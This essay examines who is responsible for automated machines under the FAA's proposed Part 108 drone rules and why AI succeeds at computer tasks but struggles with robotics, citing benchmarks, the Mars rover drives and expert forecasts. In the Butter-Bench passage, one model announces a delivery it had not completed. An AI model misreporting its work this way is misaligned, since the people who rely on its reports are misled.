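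For rocket launches, by contrast, the holder of the FAA launch licence, almost always a company, is responsible for public safety. It must have insurance or show that it can pay for damage up to an amount the FAA sets. This suits a rocket that nobody can command after lift-off, because responsibility can be assigned without treating anyone on the ground as the pilot.

On an American building site, employers must protect their workers from recognised serious hazards, and government inspectors can also cite the contractor who controls the site. If a remotely supervised excavator hits an electrician, three firms may be involved: the subcontractor that employs the electrician, the main contractor that runs the site, and the automation supplier that employs the remote supervisor. Each firm can blame another unless their contracts say who may start the machine and who must keep people away from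 it.

### Part 108 and the missing pilot

Part 108 would move responsibility for drones from the pilot to the company. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying at or below 400 feet, so it would not apply to a Caravan. Companies with larger or riskier operations would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who watch the drones and step in if necessary. The FAA's fact sheet says neither would need a pilot certificate. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* adds that coordinators would be required only "where needed". The FAA would decide case by case whether to let a company fly several drones at once.

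The agency reasons that drone companies already depend on technology more than on people. It wrote that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). Coordinators would give high-level commands, such as an order to return, rather than steer. Industry groups and many drone companies objected that this effectively rules out manual control, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A counter-proposal on DroneXL would add a category for low-risk flights, such as mapping, with a certificated remote pilot responsible for each flight.

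Hand control is much less useful to a coordinator with twenty drones than to someone flying one over a field, because the coordinator would have to ignore nineteen to steer one. The case for requiring a certificate is stronger. A pilot who can lose a certificate has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, and some standing to do so, whereas a coordinator without one answers only to an employer.

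Part 108 would also give new duties to people outside the company. According to AVweb, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, though not near airports or over the most crowded areas. A glider pilot may not be able to see a small drone soon enough to give way.

The rule was still not final in early December 2026. The FAA proposed it in August 2025, White House officials had been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026, and the law set a deadline of 7 December. Its content may not change much, since a senior Transportation Department official said in July that what the public had already seen was "very much what's coming", as FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports. Tailored rules for operators of larger new aircraft are still in development, according to the FAA's *Certification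 and Oversight of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility Aircraft* (2026).

### Blame for what there was no time to prevent

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even with little control, and so protect the system and its makers. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

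A later case shows how hard it can be to divide blame. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but they also criticised Uber's safety management and supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, so she doesn't perfectly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, but she alone faced criminal charges for a crash that investigators had traced to several causes.

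A remote supervisor often has too little time to prevent an accident. An excavator bucket turning 8 times a minute sweeps a quarter of a circle in under two seconds. If the machine's cameras miss an electrician in its path, even a supervisor watching the right screen might need 1.5 seconds to react, the link might add 0.3, and the brakes would need another 1.7. The bucket would reach him before those 3.5 seconds had passed, so it would be unfair to blame the supervisor, however alert they were expected to be.

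The same supervisor could fairly be blamed for restarting the machine after a camera warning without checking the camera, because there was time to think and a safe alternative. Blame is harder to assign when a supervisor could have prevented the accident but was busy with another machine. The person who decided how many machines each supervisor handles is then more responsible than the supervisor. Investigators would need to know what else the supervisor was handling at the time. Part 108 would require companies to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, but a name alone could make the supervisor easier to blame without showing how many other drones needed attention.

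## Why competence on a computer does not carry over to physical work

AI models now complete most of the tasks in some demanding software tests, while robots fail at most of the varied physical tasks that researchers give them. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI agents' success on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical jobs done by typing commands into a computer, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in 2026. It puts robots' success at household tasks such as folding clothes and washing dishes at only 12%. That figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 household activities, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. BEHAVIOR-1K uses simulated robots in simulated homes, so it doesn't show how a real robot would do in a real kitchen.

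A test on real robots gave a similar result. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models controlling two-armed robots on 18 tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and plugging in a charger. Each model had ten tries at each task. The best, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 23 of its 180 tries, or 12.8%, and no model managed to plug in the charger. Expert human operators, moving the same kinds of arm by remote control, succeeded every time. The arms can therefore do these tasks, and the limitation is mostly in the software.

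Models still fail at many computer tasks too. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives 40% as the best result in November on a set of 30 programming tasks. Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, because each test's designers choose how difficult to make it. RoboDojo's comparison of models and human operators is more informative, since both attempted the same tasks with the same equipment.

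The gap may be narrowing. On RoboLab, a leaderboard for simulated robot arms from the chip company NVIDIA, a system called AMP1 had a success rate of 86% in mid-November 2026, compared with 28% for π0.5. NVIDIA lists AMP1 as a language-model agent, which generally means a language model that plans the work and uses other software to carry it out. NVIDIA says that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as in a test on real robots, but their success rates could still differ. AMP1 was not among the ten models that Chen and colleagues tried on real arms.

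### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person sat at the board and moved the pieces for it.

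Moravec's paradox describes this history better than it explains it, because the evolutionary age of a skill is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Birds took millions of years to evolve flight, but engineers had a working autopilot about a decade after the first aeroplane.

### Robot foundation models

Many current attempts to close the gap use robot foundation models. Engineers train these models on broad data, such as text, images and recordings of many robots, and then usually train them further on a particular task. One common kind, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements.

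*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews, task by task, what robots could do in early 2026. It cites a Toyota Research Institute study, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a pretrained model did at least as well as single-task models on nearly every task. In three months, DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients with a 99% acceptance rate, though towels are all much alike. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% at harder items such as jeans.

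Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects and places that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded laundry and tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but most demonstrations show a single task in a single setting. No robot had come close to assembling flat-pack furniture it had not trained on. In the closest attempt, at Berkeley, a robot held the planks in place while a person drove in all the screws.

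In April 2026 the company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model it said reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). The Robot Report gives a more modest version of the company's claim, that some tasks are starting to reach the level needed for commercial use.

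### Language models in charge of robots

A general language model can also control a robot by reading its sensors and choosing its actions. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) put six such models in charge of a small wheeled robot whose job was to deliver butter. It divided the job into five parts, such as finding the right package and waiting for the customer to take the butter, and added a sixth task that combined them. The robot's own software handled mapping and steering round obstacles.

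Each model had five tries at each task. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 tries, or 40%, and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 11. A version of Gemini that Google had tuned for robots scored 27%. Three people who did not know the building averaged 95% when they controlled the robot through the same tools. The robot had no arms and drove itself to a chosen point, so difficulty with movement explains little of this gap. Every model failed to deal with a customer who had left the spot marked on the map. Grok 4 announced one delivery and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter.

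All these models now have successors, and newer ones are much better at part of the work. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked two teams of four employees to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only two teams, the difference could easily be due to who was on each team.

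In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

Those four tasks were mostly computer work, such as connecting to the robot's camera and writing a program to steer the robot. Opus 4.7 could also get the robot behind the ball, but it pushed too clumsily to bring the ball back. People using a handheld controller had managed to bring it back after some practice. Anthropic has announced that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which very few people could do.

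How well a model does depends heavily on what it has to control. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models directed each movement of a simulated arm in tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and even the best model succeeded only 5.5% of the time. Results were far better when a vision-language-action model made the movements and the language model supervised, although the pair generally did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a similar pattern in models that control robots by writing code. Their success fell sharply when researchers removed ready-made functions and the models had to work out steps such as planning a grasp.

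Language models are also slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the researchers paused the simulation between commands to give the models unlimited time, no model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

### Claude's routes on Mars

A slow model can still direct a machine if there is time to plan. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes that Claude planned, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover (*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover from Earth. Human planners normally study images and mark a series of waypoints, and the rover's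 own software steers round obstacles between them.

JPL's engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude looked for boulders and sand ripples in images taken from orbit, built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. An error could have stranded the rover, as happened in 2009 when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

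The rover's drivers also adjusted the route through a narrow corridor, because ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" therefore fits Claude's draft better than the final version. The engineers estimate that Claude's help will halve their planning time. Like the tasks that Opus 4.7 did quickly in Project Fetch, planning the route was work on a computer, and people could check it before the rover moved.

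### Possible causes of the gap

#### Scarce training data

Language models learn from trillions of words that people have already written, and robots have no comparable store of recorded movements. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a 100,000-year data gap. To see where such a number comes from, suppose a person reads 230 words a minute without ever stopping. A year has 525,600 minutes, so 12 trillion words would take

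12,000,000,000,000 ÷ (230 × 525,600) ≈ 99,000 years

By comparison, the tens of thousands of field hours behind Bedrock Robotics' model amount to about one to ten years. An hour of digging isn't equal to an hour of reading, and a model that operates an excavator has much less to learn than a chatbot, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the shortage.

The shortage mainly holds back the automation of tasks that engineers can't fully describe in rules, such as filling a bucket in mixed soil. Engineers were still able to automate flight termination.

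#### Contact forces

Small errors matter much more once a machine touches something. Suppose a robot arm pushes a plug against a socket 2 millimetres off centre, and the arm and socket together act like a spring that needs 50 newtons for each millimetre. The sideways force is

50 × 2 = 100 newtons

or about the weight of 10 kilograms, which could jam the plug or break it. An aircraft that is 2 metres to one side of its route meets practically the same air.

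In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, models often had almost no success at driving a screw or plugging in a charger, even when they completed some of the steps. According to Rivière and Denain, robots navigate better than they handle objects partly because navigation doesn't involve contact forces. Simulations of navigation also carry over to the real world more reliably than simulations of handling objects.

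An excavator's bucket presses against the ground throughout each scoop, but errors of a few centimetres seldom matter in rough digging. That may be one reason Bedrock started there and left more delicate work for later.

#### Slow trials and weak checks

A computer can often test a program in seconds. Lean, the programming language in which Claude's Fermat proof is written, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. AI companies can therefore let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and automatically reward the attempts that pass.

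An excavator that takes 25 seconds to load one bucket into a truck would need 289 days of non-stop work to make a million attempts. It would also burn fuel and wear out parts, and somebody would have to keep putting the soil back. Simulation is much faster, and the ETH Zurich researchers used it to train their bucket controller, but mixed soil is harder to simulate than air.

Success at digging is also harder to check. Sensors can measure how full the bucket is and how deep the trench is, but they may not show that a trench wall is about to slip or that the bucket has cracked Ana's old drain. An automatic reward based only on speed and depth could teach a model to dig quickly and carelessly. Flight termination is much easier to check because the software only has to compare an impact point with a line on a map.

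#### Actions that cannot be undone

A programmer can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version, but a robot's physical mistakes cannot be reversed that way. In the first Project Fetch experiment, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. In Butter-Bench, a model drove its robot over the edge of some stairs after sending it there to take a picture and warn the researchers about them.

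The risk of such accidents slows experiments with real machines, because somebody has to guard against them. But it can't be the main obstacle to automation. Destroying a rocket is irreversible, yet equipment can now do it without a person making the decision. Engineers can test that decision in simulation before lift-off, much as JPL simulated the drives on Mars beforehand.

#### The reliability that a shift requires

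A success rate that sounds excellent can be too low for a machine that repeats the same action all day. Suppose an excavator completes 99.9% of its 25-second loading cycles without a failure. A ten-hour shift has 36,000 ÷ 25 = 1,440 cycles, so the expected number of failures is

1,440 × 0.001 ≈ 1.4

and the chance of a whole shift without one is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%.

A contractor could easily accept that if each failure meant a half-empty bucket or a short call to a supervisor. But if one failure in a hundred broke a pipe, the excavator would break one about every 69 shifts. Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists suggest that warehouse robots succeed at handling goods more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Companies can use them at that success rate because a failed pick usually does little damage and a person can correct it. Similarly, a programmer can often discard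 a model's bad answer before it does any harm.

### Why engineers automated flight before digging

| Possible cause | Flying a planned route | Digging | Destroying a stray rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce training data | Little effect, because rules work | Serious in mixed soil | Little effect, because rules work |
| Contact forces | Mainly on the runway | Throughout the scoop | None |
| Slow, costly trials | Good simulators help | Soil is hard to simulate | Good simulators help |
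| Weak automatic checks | Position is easy to check | Some damage stays hidden | Impact point is easy to check |
| Actions that cannot be undone | Some, such as a bad landing | Some, such as a broken pipe | The whole decision |
| Reliability needed | Extremely high | Depends on the type of failure | Very high |

Digging is the hardest of these tasks in terms of data, contact, trials and checks. Mistakes in flying an aircraft or destroying a rocket usually have worse consequences, but engineers automated both before any contractor ran an excavator with an empty cab. So danger doesn't seem to make a physical task harder for a machine. It mostly affects how much proof regulators want before the operator leaves.

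In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on a wing. His autopilot's gyroscopes directly measured the tilt it had to correct. The forces on a wing usually change smoothly, and most aircraft tend to return to steady flight after a small disturbance, whereas a bucket stuck in clay stays stuck. Aviation authorities have also standardized runways, procedures and radio phrases, but every building site is different.

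Engineers can trust scripted rules to destroy a stray rocket because they can work out the right responses before launch, which they can't do for digging ground that nobody has dug yet.

### Forecasts that the gap will close soon

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for when robots could run a household on their own was 2030. He expects that once robots are good enough for companies to put them to work, the data they record on the job will make them useful for more jobs. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would gather 100,000 years of experience in a year.

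AI could speed up the engineering too. In NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, coding agents run their own research on real robots to get better at pushing a T-shaped block into place and inserting a pin. Both tasks avoid the problem of weak checks because their results are easy to measure, but engineers could break many harder jobs into steps like these. A language-model agent's high score on RoboLab also suggests that progress on computers can carry over to robots through planning and code, even if language models remain poor at direct control.

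Ilie and colleagues think that mid-2026 Claude models could very likely program the robot to fetch the ball, given more time and supporting software. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, predicted in April 2025 that robots would surpass the best human surgeons in about five years. His earlier prediction that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 did not come true.

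### Forecasts that it will last

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that robots will not learn to use their hands mainly by watching videos of people. In a 2025 essay, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that videos do not record what they sense. He predicts that robots in practical use will still be far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

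RoboDojo provides some evidence against Brooks. Remote controls for robot arms often give the operator little or no sense of touch. If that was true of the ones Chen and colleagues used, the experts plugged in a charger and capped a pen mostly by sight, so software might be able to do the same. Brooks could reply that the experts could guess from a picture what the contact would feel like because they had handled objects all their lives, experience that a model trained only on pictures lacks.

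Goldberg bases his doubts on the data gap. In 2025 he said that he did not expect humanoid robots to match the skills of human workers within ten years. He recommends that companies use conventional engineering to make robots useful now and collect data while the robots work, as Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, does with parcel sorting. Goldberg and Levine therefore agree on much of the method, but they disagree about how soon robots will be good enough for a large fleet to pay for itself and how much data the fleet must then collect.

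All four men have helped to found companies that make robots or the software for them, and their forecasts tend to favour their own approach. They are also mostly talking about robot hands and household work, where the sceptics' arguments are stronger than they are for digging. An excavator is useful with a driver in the cab, so a company can record skilled work before its software can do any. A thousand excavators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record two million hours annually. Their hydraulic pressure also provides a rough substitute for touch. A contractor could therefore have an excavator that digs well on its own in most soils long before anyone can buy a robot that assembles furniture.
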